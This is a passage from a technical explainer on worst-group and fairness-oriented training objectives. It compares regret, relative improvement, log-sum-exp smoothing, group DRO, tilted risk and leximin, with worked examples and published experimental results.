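*Contextures* (2025) reports tests of two worst-case methods on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending, with white, non-white, male and female defendants as overlapping groups. Both methods had lower accuracy than average training, overall and in the worst group. Adding incorrect labels to a cleaned version of the data barely affected average training but sharply reduced both methods' accuracy and made their training unstable. One of the methods trains only on the individual cases with the highest losses, so bad labels probably affect it more than group DRO, which averages losses within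 each group. A group with many bad labels would still get extra weight under group DRO, as happened with the flipped labels in Piratla and colleagues' test.

### Relative improvement

Regret removes differences in the lowest possible loss, but it still counts a unit of loss equally in every group. If B's loss in the example were measured in units that made every figure four times as large, minimising the largest regret would give $\theta = 1/3$ instead of 0.5, although nothing about the group had changed. This matters when groups' losses come from different tasks, or from comparisons with different specialist models, as in Chen and colleagues' work.

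Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose a scale that does not depend on the units. With $\theta_0$ as the baseline, group $g$'s relative improvement is

$$\rho_g(\theta) = \frac{L_g(\theta_0) - L_g(\theta)}{L_g(\theta_0) - L_g^*}.$$

The value of $\rho_g$ is 0 at the baseline, 1 at the group's own best model and negative if the group does worse than the baseline. The objective is to maximise the smallest $\rho_g$. Adding a constant to a group's loss, or multiplying the loss by a positive number, does not change $\rho_g$.

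Han and colleagues prove that the resulting model leaves no group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is itself an available model. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of 0, so the best available model must give every group at least 0. If the baseline is not available, for example because the new model lacks one of the baseline's inputs, the guarantee still holds as long as some available model would improve on the baseline for every group. Otherwise, at least one group may be worse off.

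The same argument applies to plain gain over a baseline, so relative improvement is not the only measure that gives this protection. But with plain gain, a group with little to gain can determine the whole result. In the example, for $\theta$ between 0 and 1, A can gain at most 1 and B gains at least 3, so maximising the smaller gain means maximising A's gain alone. Minimising regret gives no guarantee relative to the baseline.

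### Groups as parties to a bargain

Han and colleagues derive their proposal from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties should divide the gains from an agreement. The groups are the parties, and each wants a low loss. If they cannot agree on a model, they all fall back on the baseline. Each group's ideal outcome is the model that is best for it alone. On this view, each of the four scales corresponds to a known rule for reaching an agreement:

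| Scale | Bargaining rule | What developers need besides the current losses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | Rawlsian | Nothing |
| Regret | Equal loss | Each group's lowest possible loss |
| Gain over a baseline | Egalitarian | A baseline |
| Relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | A baseline and each group's lowest possible loss |

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the last rule in 1975. For two parties, it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the outcome is Pareto optimal, identical parties are treated alike, the outcome does not depend on the units in which anyone measures their gains, and the rule satisfies individual monotonicity, which concerns what happens when more outcomes become available. With three or more groups, no rule satisfies all four in their original form, so Han and colleagues weaken two of them and break ties by maximising the second-smallest relative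 improvement, then the third, and so on (a refinement known as leximin).

Han and colleagues describe the fourth condition as a guarantee that a richer set of models cannot harm any group, which is too strong. Suppose the baseline gives both groups a loss of 3, and the only other model gives both a loss of 2. Each group then achieves 100% of its possible gain. Now add a model that gives A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 3, and let developers choose between the two models at random for each case. A's possible gain has doubled, so the old model gives A only 50% of it. Relative improvement now uses the new model a third of the time, which gives both groups 67% and raises B's loss from 2 to 2.33. The original condition protects B only when A's best possible result stays the same. Han and colleagues' comparison of the rules lists the stronger property as one that relative improvement violates. A larger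 network could therefore make one group worse off by raising what another group could achieve.

### Evidence from census data

To find out how much groups differ in their possible gains, Han and colleagues used 2018 American census survey data on full-time workers. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of income from one feature at a time (age, education, marital status or whether the person was the head of the household). They did this for all 50 states, grouping workers either by sex or by race (white and non-white), which makes 400 configurations. The baseline predicted the same mean for everyone. For each configuration, they divided the possible gain of men by that of women, or that of white workers by that of non-white workers.

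This gap ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was close to even (between 0.8 and 1.25) in 108 configurations (27%). In another 26%, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. These large gaps were far more common by race (91 of 200 configurations) than by sex (13 of 200). For household status and race, 43 of the 50 states had a large gap and none was close to even.

The most striking example is predicting income from age in North Dakota, where non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain as white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers a relative improvement of 82% and white workers one of −74%, which means that predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age and predicted the mean for everyone. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave both groups 57%. The appendix also plots the group DRO solution for this case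 but gives no percentages.

The regret solution looks worse in percentages than in units of loss. Suppose white workers' possible gain is 1 unit, which makes non-white workers' about 10. Minimising the largest regret leaves white workers 1.74 units above their lowest possible loss and non-white workers 1.8 units above theirs, so the two regrets are nearly equal, as intended. Switching to relative improvement lowers white workers' loss by 1.31 units and raises non-white workers' by 2.5. The average loss still falls, because most workers in the state are white, but each non-white worker loses about twice what each white worker gains. Developers who think an error of a given size is equally bad for anyone could reasonably object to that trade-off.

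Two other cases follow the same pattern. With age and race in Hawaii, minimising regret gave non-white workers 24% of their possible gain and white workers 78%. With education and sex in North Dakota, it gave women 58% and left men below the baseline, at −28%.

Han and colleagues chose three states for close study because their gaps were large, so these cases show how severe the problem with regret can be but not how common it is. Single-feature models also exaggerate the problem. With all four features, the gap ratios in California fell to 1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race, but those in North Dakota remained uneven, at 0.53 and 0.32.

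### Choosing a baseline

Relative improvement depends on the baseline. In the example with groups A and B, a baseline of $\theta = 2$ leads to $\theta = 2/3$, but a baseline of $\theta = -1$ leads to $\theta = 1/3$. Moving from the first result to the second raises A's loss from 0.71 to 1.04 and lowers B's from 0.54 to 0.21. A group that does badly at the baseline has a larger possible gain, so it needs a larger absolute gain to reach the same percentage of it. Anyone who can influence the baseline can therefore influence the result.

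Han and colleagues recommend a simple baseline that ignores the inputs, such as the mean outcome in regression. They also allow an existing model with fewer inputs, but advise against a model that is already a compromise between the groups, such as one trained to minimise average loss. Another reason to avoid such a baseline is that, if it is available and Pareto optimal, the guarantee against harm prevents any group's results from improving. In the example, with a baseline of $\theta = 0.5$, the method returns $\theta = 0.5$. Developers who want to correct an unequal model therefore cannot use it as the baseline if it is already Pareto optimal.

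Even a simple baseline can favour one group. When the loss is squared error and the baseline predicts one mean for everyone, a group's possible gain is the variation within the group that its best model explains, plus the squared distance between the group's mean and the overall mean. A small group usually has less influence on the overall mean, so this distance can be large even if the feature predicts nothing. This may help explain why the ratios for age and race are extreme in opposite directions in North Dakota, where non-white workers are the minority, and Hawaii, where white workers are the minority. Han and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how well age predicts income, but measuring gains against a baseline with a separate mean for each group would test that explanation more directly.

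Another possible baseline is what each group could achieve alone. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* uses this baseline for problems in which a learner tries different options to find out which ones work, and several groups share the losses from trying poor ones. It measures each group's benefit as the reduction in its regret compared with learning alone. Hospitals deciding whether to join a shared model could similarly compare it with the models they can train on their own patients.

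### Estimating the lowest possible loss

Both regret and relative improvement require an estimate of each group's lowest possible loss. The usual method is to train a separate model on that group's data, but when the group is small, the estimate can be too low or too high. A flexible model can memorise a few hundred cases, so its training loss will be too low and the group will seem to have more to gain than it does. Its loss on new cases may be too high, because a model that also learned from other groups might do better, and the group will then seem to have less to gain than it does.

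Relative improvement can magnify these errors. Suppose a group has a loss of 0.50 at the baseline and 0.45 under the current model, and its lowest possible loss is 0.40. Its relative improvement is 50%. If developers estimate the lowest loss at 0.30, they will calculate 25% and give the group extra weight. If they estimate it at 0.45, they will calculate 100% and conclude that the group cannot improve further. Han and colleagues' error bound magnifies errors in the same way, because it divides the error in the estimated losses by the smallest possible gain in any group. The bound does not cover models with more parameters than data points, including many neural networks.

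Agarwal and Zhang face a similar difficulty with regret. Their guarantee for every group includes an error term set by the hardest group to estimate. For separate groups, this term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of cases in the smallest group. Their variant divides each group's regret by a measure of that group's sampling uncertainty, so a group with 1% of the data would count about a fifth as much as a group with 25%. This does little harm if one model is best for everyone, but if groups conflict, it favours the larger ones, which defeats the usual purpose of min-max training.

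Han and colleagues say that none of the criteria, including their own, dominates the others. The plain-language summary of *Maximin Relative Improvement* describes the bargaining framework as a guide for matching a criterion to one's goals. Relative improvement is most useful when losses are in different units, the baseline is uncontroversial, and every group has enough data and a substantial possible gain. Regret is simpler when losses share a meaningful unit but noise differs between groups. Raw loss is safer when the estimates of the lowest loss are unreliable and the groups' outcomes are about equally predictable.

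### When the lowest possible loss reflects poor data

A group's lowest possible loss depends on the available models and data, so a high value does not mean that its cases are inherently hard to predict. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves that if two groups come from the same population but one records extra tests, that group's lowest possible loss is no higher than the other's, provided its models can ignore the extra tests. The paper treats this as a reason to compare groups by regret, but it is also a reason for caution, because regret leaves out any loss that results from a group recording fewer tests.

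Suppose two hospitals have similar patients, but only one records a useful blood test. The lowest possible loss is 0.10 with the test and 0.30 without it, and the shared model's losses are 0.15 and 0.30 respectively. Regret, the loss above the lowest possible, is 0.05 at the hospital with the test and 0 at the other. By this measure the hospital with the test is worse off, although patients at the other hospital have twice the loss. More training cannot lower their loss, but recording the blood test could cut it by up to 0.20. Developers who monitor only regret would see zero for that hospital and have no reason to look for the missing test.

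Subtracting the lowest possible loss is reasonable when clerks enter some of a group's outcomes wrongly at random. These errors give even a model that learns the correct rule a high measured loss, although its predictions may serve patients well. Consistent mistakes are harder to detect on any of the four scales. If doctors routinely miss a disease in one group, a model can learn to miss it too and still have low loss and low regret.

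Developers who train on regret or relative improvement should therefore also report each group's raw loss and investigate any group whose lowest possible loss is unusually high. They can ask experts to relabel a random sample of the group's cases, compare its inputs with those of other groups, and try a larger model. If any of these substantially lowers the group's loss, the supposedly irreducible error was partly due to how little effort others had put into the group's data.

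## Replacing the maximum with a smooth maximum

Whatever the scale, overshoot and neglect both arise because the maximum depends only on the group that is currently worst off. A smooth maximum stays close to the largest group loss but depends on every group's loss, and it changes gradually when another group becomes the worst off.

### Log-sum-exp

The usual choice is a function called log-sum-exp. For $N$ groups and a positive number $\delta$, the temperature, it is

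$$S_\delta(\theta) = \delta \ln \sum_{g=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{L_g(\theta)}{\delta}\right).$$

The exponential makes large losses count far more than small ones, and the logarithm turns the sum back into units of loss. The temperature is in the same units.

Let $M$ be the largest group loss. The sum includes $\exp(M/\delta)$, and its other terms are positive, so it is at least $\exp(M/\delta)$. It has $N$ terms, none larger than $\exp(M/\delta)$, so it is at most $N\exp(M/\delta)$. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\delta$ gives

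$$\max_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; S_\delta(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta) + \delta \ln N.$$

The smooth maximum therefore never understates the worst loss and overstates it by at most $\delta \ln N$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the three hospital models from the first example have smooth maxima of 0.602 (Model 1), 0.431 (Model 2) and 0.456 (Model 3). This breaks the tie between Models 2 and 3 in favour of Model 2.

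The bounds also limit how much the worst-off group can lose from the substitution. If $\theta_\delta$ minimises the smooth maximum and $\theta^*$ minimises the true one, then

$$\max_g L_g(\theta_\delta) \le S_\delta(\theta_\delta) \le S_\delta(\theta^*) \le \max_g L_g(\theta^*) + \delta \ln N.$$

The worst loss under $\theta_\delta$ is thus within $\delta \ln N$ of the best attainable. This bound grows slowly with the number of groups, tripling when $N$ goes from 10 to 1,000.

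Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, consider every convex function that never falls below the maximum and whose gradient changes no faster than that of log-sum-exp. When $N$ is large, each of these functions must exceed the maximum by at least about $0.81\,\delta \ln N$ somewhere. For every $N$, some of them are slightly tighter than log-sum-exp, but when $N$ is large they can close at most about a fifth of its gap above the maximum.

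### How the weights arise

The gradient of the smooth maximum is a weighted average of the group gradients:

$$\nabla S_\delta = \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{\exp(L_g/\delta)}{\sum_h \exp(L_h/\delta)}.$$

These weights, called the softmax of the losses, are all positive and add up to one. If one group's loss is $\delta$ higher than another's, it gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. For Model 2 at $\delta = 0.1$, hospital C gets 74% of the weight, B 16% and A 10%, whereas the true maximum would give C all of it. The weights approach those of the true maximum as $\delta$ falls towards zero, and become closer to equal for all groups, whatever their size, as $\delta$ grows.

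The same weights come out of a modified version of the game between learner and opponent. Suppose the opponent receives the weighted loss plus a reward for spreading the weight:

$$\max_q \Big[\sum_g q_g L_g + \delta H(q)\Big], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_g q_g \ln q_g.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the weights. It is 0 when one group has all the weight and $\ln N$ when every group has the same. To find the opponent's best choice, rewrite the definition of $w_g$ as $L_g = S_\delta + \delta \ln w_g$ and substitute it into the opponent's payoff, which becomes

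$$S_\delta - \delta \sum_g q_g \ln \frac{q_g}{w_g}.$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $w$, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = w$. The opponent therefore does best with the softmax weights, which give a payoff of $S_\delta$. At a low temperature, the reward for spreading weight across groups is small, so the opponent concentrates its weight on the worst-off group.

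### Why smoothing cures neglect, and how slowly

Log-sum-exp, like the average, rises whenever any group's loss rises. Any exact minimiser is therefore Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a lower smooth maximum. This holds at every temperature, even when the losses are not convex.

Group C, whose loss is $(\varphi - 0.9)^2$, never influenced training on the true maximum. Under the smooth maximum with $\delta = 1$ and a step size of 0.25, it starts with 29% of the weight. Ten steps cut its loss from 0.81 to about 0.09, and further training eventually brings the loss to 0.

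Lower temperatures make this fix very slow. At $\delta = 0.1$, once the losses of groups A and B have settled at 1, group C has only about 7% of the weight, and that share shrinks as its loss falls. With a step size of 0.04, C's loss takes about 350 steps to reach 0.49 and more than 6,000 further steps to reach 0.25. C's loss is still 0 at the exact minimiser, but a developer who stopped training after an ordinary number of steps would see a result much like neglect of C.

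Neural networks add another difficulty, because training may stop where the gradient is zero but the smooth maximum is not at its lowest. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* proves only that such a point is Pareto stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the group gradients is zero. This guarantee is much weaker, because a Pareto stationary model can still be dominated by one far away in parameter space.

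### Overshoot and the step size

For groups A and B, with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, the gradient of the smooth maximum is

$$2\theta + 2\tanh(2\theta/\delta),$$

which passes smoothly through zero at $\theta = 0$. The true maximum has a kink there. Starting again from $\theta = 0.1$ with a step size of 0.25, training at $\delta = 1$ goes as follows:

| Step | θ | Loss at A | Loss at B | Weight on B |
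|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.049 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 3 | −0.012 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The first step cuts the worst loss from 1.21 to 1.10, whereas the same step on the hard maximum raises it to 2.10. Training still passes the balanced point at every step, but its distance from that point roughly halves each time, and the worst loss converges to 1.

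The temperature $\delta$ has to be high enough for the step size. Near the minimum of the smooth maximum, gradient descent converges only if the step size times the curvature (the second derivative) is below 2. The curvature at $\theta = 0$ is $2 + 4/\delta$, so the step size must stay below $\delta/(\delta+2)$, which is 0.33 at $\delta = 1$ but only 0.048 at $\delta = 0.1$. A step size of 0.25 therefore works only when $\delta$ is above 2/3. With that step size at $\delta = 0.5$, $\theta$ ends up jumping between about 0.26 and −0.26, with a worst loss of 1.58.

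*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that explains the $4/\delta$. The curvature of the smooth maximum is the weighted average of the groups' curvatures plus $1/\delta$ times the weighted variance of their gradients. In the example, both groups have a curvature of 2, and their gradients at $\theta = 0$ are −2 and 2, which have a variance of 4. The curvature there is therefore $2 + 4/\delta$. The more the groups' gradients differ, the smaller the steps have to be at a given temperature. If all the gradients were the same, the temperature would not affect the step size.

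Smoothing reduces the number of training steps from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ only when combined with an accelerated method, such as Yurii Nesterov's. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group loss, developers need a $\delta$ of roughly $\varepsilon/\ln N$, and the curvature then grows like $\ln N/\varepsilon$. Plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to the curvature divided by $\varepsilon$, which is again on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With an accelerated method, the number of steps grows only with the square root of that ratio. The result that Samakhoana and Grimmer describe combines smoothing and acceleration in this way, for convex losses and exact gradients. Pee and Royset, in *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, warn that smoothing methods may converge only sublinearly, so that each further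 digit of accuracy can take more steps than the one before.

### Choosing the temperature and lowering it in stages

Because A and B mirror each other, $\theta = 0$ minimises the smooth maximum at every temperature. Most problems lack this symmetry. The pair of losses that served to compare the four scales, $0.6 + (\theta-1)^2$ for A and $0.1 + \theta^2$ for B, gives these minimisers:

| Temperature | θ | Loss at A | Loss at B |
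|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Zero (true maximum) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Raising the temperature $\delta$ shifts the result from the min-max model towards the model with the lowest average loss over groups. At $\delta = 1$, group A's loss is 0.11 higher than under the true maximum and B's is 0.22 lower. The guaranteed bound on A's extra loss, $\delta \ln 2$, is 0.69, so it is loose here. Developers who can set a limit on the worst-off group's extra loss can divide that limit by $\ln N$ to get a safe temperature. For 11 hospitals and a limit of 0.02, $\delta$ is about 0.008.

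Such a low temperature forces small steps and makes the weights sensitive to noise. Suppose two groups have the same true loss, but one group's measured loss happens to be 0.2 higher on a small batch. At $\delta = 1$ the weights become 55% and 45%, while at $\delta = 0.05$ they become 98% and 2%. When $\delta$ is much smaller than the measurement noise, training again jumps from group to group.

Developers can avoid taking small steps from the outset by lowering the temperature in stages. Training starts with a high $\delta$ and large steps, which bring the model near the minimum of an easy problem. When the gradient becomes small, the developer lowers $\delta$ and continues from the current model. Each stage then starts close to its own solution, so the model has less distance to cover when the temperature is low and the objective is sharply curved. Cui and colleagues multiply $\delta$ by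 a fixed fraction each time the squared length of the update direction falls below a threshold. Their convergence proof assumes that every step is small enough to lower the objective, so the step size must shrink too. In the example, halving $\delta$ from 1 to 0.5 while keeping a step size of 0.25 would make the model overshoot again.

The practical benefit of staging is uncertain. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization* cites theory that staging speeds up convergence, but its own experiments with a staged schedule showed no clear improvement, and its main results use a fixed temperature. The paper also tested four temperatures on five engineering design problems, scoring each method by how far its set of trade-offs fell short of the best possible set. Smoothing beat the hard maximum in 19 of the 20 combinations of problem and temperature. The exception was the design of a rocket injector, where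 the highest temperature did worse than no smoothing. The best temperature differed between problems.

A fixed temperature is even harder to choose in reinforcement learning, because the scale of the objectives changes as the system learns. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, therefore adjust the temperature during training. Their controller gradually lowers it while the objectives' gradients agree and raises it when they conflict. This matches the curvature formula, in which disagreement between gradients makes low temperatures unstable. They tested the controller on a robot that has to search an area while limiting its exposure. They report that the controller found trade-offs that weighted sums could not reach and fixed temperatures reached only unstably.

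Trying several temperatures need not weaken statistical guarantees. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a bound on the difference between training and true loss for each group implies a bound of the same form for the smooth maximum, at all temperatures at once.

### Cui and colleagues' two-stage method

Cui and colleagues combined the smooth maximum with limits on unequal treatment within each client. Their main measure of unequal treatment is the difference in the rate of positive predictions between two groups defined by race or gender. Each client sets its own limit on this difference.

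The first stage minimises a smooth loss, the log-sum-exp of the client losses. A second log-sum-exp combines the amounts by which clients exceed their limits. Log-sum-exp is never less than the maximum, so every client meets its limit whenever this second function is at or below zero. In that case, the next step lowers the smooth loss. Otherwise, the step reduces the amounts by which clients exceed their limits, using a direction that does not raise the smooth loss.

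The second stage starts from the resulting model and lowers the average client loss without raising any client's loss or breaking the limits. At each step, a small optimisation problem finds a mixture of gradients that meets these conditions, and training stops when no such mixture exists. If the first stage were solved exactly, the second would change nothing, because the model would already be Pareto optimal. The second stage helps when the first stops early or has lowered the temperature so far that some clients have almost no weight. In the running example, it would leave the losses of A and B at 1 and quickly bring C's loss to 0.

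To compare their method with earlier ones, Cui and colleagues also ran it without the limits. In the census data, one client was people with doctorates and the other was people without. In eICU, a collection of intensive care records, the clients were 11 hospitals, and the task was to predict whether a stay would exceed a week. All the models were logistic regressions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

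| Method | Doctorate | No doctorate | Worst hospital | Average over hospital data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of the loss | 74.4 | 82.4 | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 73.0 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | 74.9 | 82.8 | 60.5 | 67.4 |

The new method did best for both clients on the census data, but the margins are small. On people with doctorates, it led agnostic federated learning by 1.9 points, which is less than the 2.2 points by which agnostic federated learning varied between runs. The figures for the two rival methods also come from an earlier paper, not from new runs.

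In the hospital experiment, the method raised accuracy at the worst hospital by 2.4 points compared with agnostic federated learning but lowered average accuracy by 2.6, so at least one other hospital must have done worse. This does not contradict the second stage's guarantee, which covers only training loss, and only relative to the model at the end of the first stage. The three methods performed almost equally on another task, predicting deaths in hospital.

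The method of Cui and colleagues compares better with the limits in place. The method of Martinez and colleagues reached 61.4% accuracy at the worst hospital and 65.8% on average, with a largest racial gap of 11.9 points. With a limit of 10 points, Cui and colleagues' method matched that worst-hospital accuracy, averaged 69.1% and reduced the largest gap to 9.3 points. With a limit of 5 points, its accuracy at the worst hospital was 60.9% and the largest gap fell to 6.8 points, lower than any rival method's but still above the limit.

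Both the worst and the average accuracy were higher with the 10-point limit than with no limit, even though adding limits can only shrink the set of models to choose from. The difference must come from training, the random division of the data, or the gap between training loss and test accuracy. Differences of one or two points between methods in these experiments are therefore hard to interpret.

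None of the experiments, in the main text or the appendix, isolates the effect of the smoothing. Cui and colleagues did not run their method with the hard maximum in place of log-sum-exp, and they did not report results for the model at the end of the first stage. Any advantage could come from the smooth maximum, the second stage, the choice of step direction or the tuning.

### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

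A closer comparison of the smooth and hard maximum comes from multi-objective optimisation, where the aim is to balance several objectives instead of several groups. A standard way to combine them, Tchebycheff scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. Its smooth version, from *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization*, is

$$\mu \ln \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(f_i - z_i^*)}{\mu}\right),$$

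where $f_i$ is the value of objective $i$, $z_i^*$ is its ideal value and $\lambda_i$ is its importance. The importance weights add up to one. If each objective is a group loss, each $z_i^*$ is the lowest loss available to that group and all the $\lambda_i$ are equal, this is the smooth maximum of the groups' regrets. The parameter $\mu$ then corresponds to a temperature of $N\mu$, so developers cannot copy values of $\mu$ from one problem to another with a different number of groups.

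The paper's experiments compared networks trained on several tasks at once with separate networks for each task. The datasets were NYUv2 (images of indoor scenes), Office-31 (pictures of objects from three sources) and QM9 (properties of molecules). The figures are average changes in performance relative to the separate networks.

| Dataset | Tasks | Equal weights | Hard maximum | Smooth maximum |
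|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 3 | +0.9% | −5.7% | +8.5% |
| Office-31 | 3 | −0.6% | −0.7% | +1.5% |
| QM9 | 11 | −146% | −252% | −58% |

The smooth maximum beat the hard one on every task in all three datasets. The hard maximum's models were therefore not Pareto optimal, and their higher errors on the other tasks were not necessary for helping the worst one. This is the most direct evidence that replacing the maximum can remove avoidable harm, although the tasks had separate output layers and so conflicted less than groups that must share a whole model. Part of the gain may also come from rescaling the losses. Before applying the smooth maximum, the researchers divided each task's loss by its value after the second pass through the data, which would favour the smooth maximum if the hard maximum used the original losses.

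Smoothing adds almost no computation to each step. The smooth maximum is a single number, so one backward pass through the network yields its gradient. Methods that find the shortest mixture of gradients need a separate gradient for each task, and on QM9 the best-known of them took 5.7 times as long.

Later work has extended the method more than it has retested this comparison. *Few for Many* (2024) applies it to small sets of solutions that together cover many objectives, but guarantees only that no other solution is better on every objective. Model 3 in the hospital table would meet that condition. *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (Ye, Goli and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation to choose which experiments to run next, but does not compare it with the hard maximum.

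### Other ways to soften the maximum

Group DRO also uses exponentials, but each update starts from the previous weights. If $\eta$ is the small constant in that update, the new weights solve

$$\max_q \Big[\sum_g q_g L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_g q_g \ln\frac{q_g}{q_g^{\text{old}}}\Big].$$

This is the opponent's problem from before, with the old weights in place of equal ones. The penalty discourages sudden changes but does not keep the weight spread across groups, so a group that stays below the maximum loses weight round after round. After $T$ rounds from equal weights, the weights are the softmax of the groups' average past losses at temperature $1/(\eta T)$, and this temperature falls as training continues.

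With $\eta = 0.5$, a step size of 0.25 and exact losses, group DRO cuts group C's loss from 0.81 to about 0.19 in the first dozen or so rounds. By then C's weight is nearly zero, and its loss stays at that level however long training continues. Log-sum-exp at $\delta = 1$ keeps C's weight at 15% or more throughout this example.

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that exponential weights often do badly on new data. Its method instead ranks groups by accuracy and gives the worst ones extra weight, which declines slowly down the list. This limits the influence of a single extreme loss, but it also limits how much the weights reflect whether a group does slightly worse than the others or fails completely.

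Tilted empirical risk minimisation applies log-sum-exp to individual cases as well as groups. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, introduced it to machine learning with the objective

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$ and $t$, the tilt, plays the role of $1/\delta$. Dividing by $n$ only subtracts a constant. With a large positive tilt, the objective approaches the highest loss on any single case, which makes it vulnerable to wrong labels. A negative tilt does the reverse and plays down the cases with the highest losses. In a two-level version, developers can use a negative tilt within each group, to discount mislabelled cases, and a positive one between groups, to help the worst-off. That could suit data like Piratla and colleagues' group with flipped labels, provided the bad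 labels are a minority that the model does not fit. Training took up to two or three times as long as average training in the cases they studied.

Raising each group's loss to a power before adding them up also emphasises the largest loss, as Li, Sanjabi and colleagues do in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. If the objective is $\sum_g L_g^p$, each group's gradient gets a weight proportional to $L_g^{p-1}$. The relative weights therefore depend on ratios between losses, whereas those of log-sum-exp depend on differences. With $p = 3$, a group with a loss of 0.4 gets four times the weight of one with 0.2. If both losses rise by 1, perhaps because the outcomes are noisier, the ratio of weights falls to 1.36, while log-sum-exp would leave it unchanged. Powers work better when the unit of loss is arbitrary, because multiplying all the losses by the same number doesn't change the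 relative weights, whereas log-sum-exp would need a new temperature. Both methods have a parameter to tune, and Cui and colleagues object that the power method may not even out results without an extensive search.

### The limits of smoothing

Changing the temperature cannot remove a true conflict between groups. For groups A and B, every version of the smooth maximum raises B's loss to 1, just as the true maximum does. When the groups are not symmetrical, a higher temperature can reduce such a rise, but only by leaving the worst-off group with a higher loss. Deciding how much loss to accept for one group to reduce the other's is not a technical matter. Smoothing also does not guarantee that a group does at least as well as it did under an earlier model.

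The result also depends on how developers divide the data into groups. Suppose they split group B into two halves with identical losses. The true maximum does not change, but log-sum-exp now counts B twice, which is equivalent to adding $\delta \ln 2$ to its loss. At $\delta = 1$, the minimiser moves from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = -0.115$, so A's loss rises from 1 to 1.24 and B's falls to 0.78. At $\delta = 0.1$ the effect is smaller, with a loss of 1.03 for A and 0.97 for B. A hospital network that registered as five clients instead of one could shift the shared model in its own patients' favour in the same way.

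Developers can prevent this by multiplying each exponential by the group's share of the cases, $p_g$:

$$\delta \ln \sum_g p_g \exp\!\left(\frac{L_g}{\delta}\right).$$

If each group is weighted by its share of the cases, splitting a group into two identical halves has no effect, because their shares add up to the original share. But this weighting reduces the influence of small groups. Compared with a group that has half the cases, a group with 1% counts as if its loss were $3.9\,\delta$ lower, which brings back some of the disadvantage that min-max training was supposed to correct. Lowering $\delta$ shrinks both distortions but requires smaller steps and makes the weights noisier.

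## Protecting the other groups and measuring what they give up

A smooth maximum gives every group some weight, but it does not limit how much any group can lose. Developers who want such a limit can train in three steps:

1. Find the lowest worst-group loss that the available models allow.
2. Hold the worst loss at that level and reduce the other groups' losses as far as possible. This removes harm that helps nobody.
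3. Let the worst loss rise a little at a time, retrain, and record every group's loss. The results show what protecting the worst-off group costs the others.

Across the three hospitals, Models 2 and 3 both achieve the lowest worst loss, 0.40. Removing needless harm rules out Model 3, because Model 2 dominates it. If developers let the worst loss rise to 0.60, they can again choose Model 1, which has lower losses at A and B.

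Developers who remove needless harm must still choose between the remaining groups when lowering one group's loss raises another's. Suppose a fourth model has losses of 0.15 at A, 0.38 at B and 0.40 at C. Its worst loss is the same as Model 2's, and its average is lower (0.198 against 0.225) because most patients are at A, but B's loss is 0.13 higher. Developers who minimise the average would choose the fourth model, while those who keep putting the worse-off first would choose Model 2. The second stage of Cui and colleagues' method avoids this choice by making only changes that raise no client's loss, so its result depends on where it starts.

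### Leximin

Leximin (short for lexicographic min-max), which Han and colleagues use to break ties, puts the worse-off first at every stage. Applied to losses, it minimises the largest loss, then the second largest among the models that achieve the first minimum, and so on. The ranking is by loss, so the second-worst-off group may differ between models. Model 2's losses in descending order are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, and the fourth model's are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.15. Leximin ranks Model 2 higher because its second-largest loss is smaller, however many patients A has. An exact leximin model is always Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would rank higher.

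Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, turned leximin into a training method and found that it can be very unstable. In their example there are two models, and developers may choose between them at random for each case. With a gap of 0.002 between the models' worst errors, the example looks like this:

| | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Error in group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
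| First model | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.502 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each half the time | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

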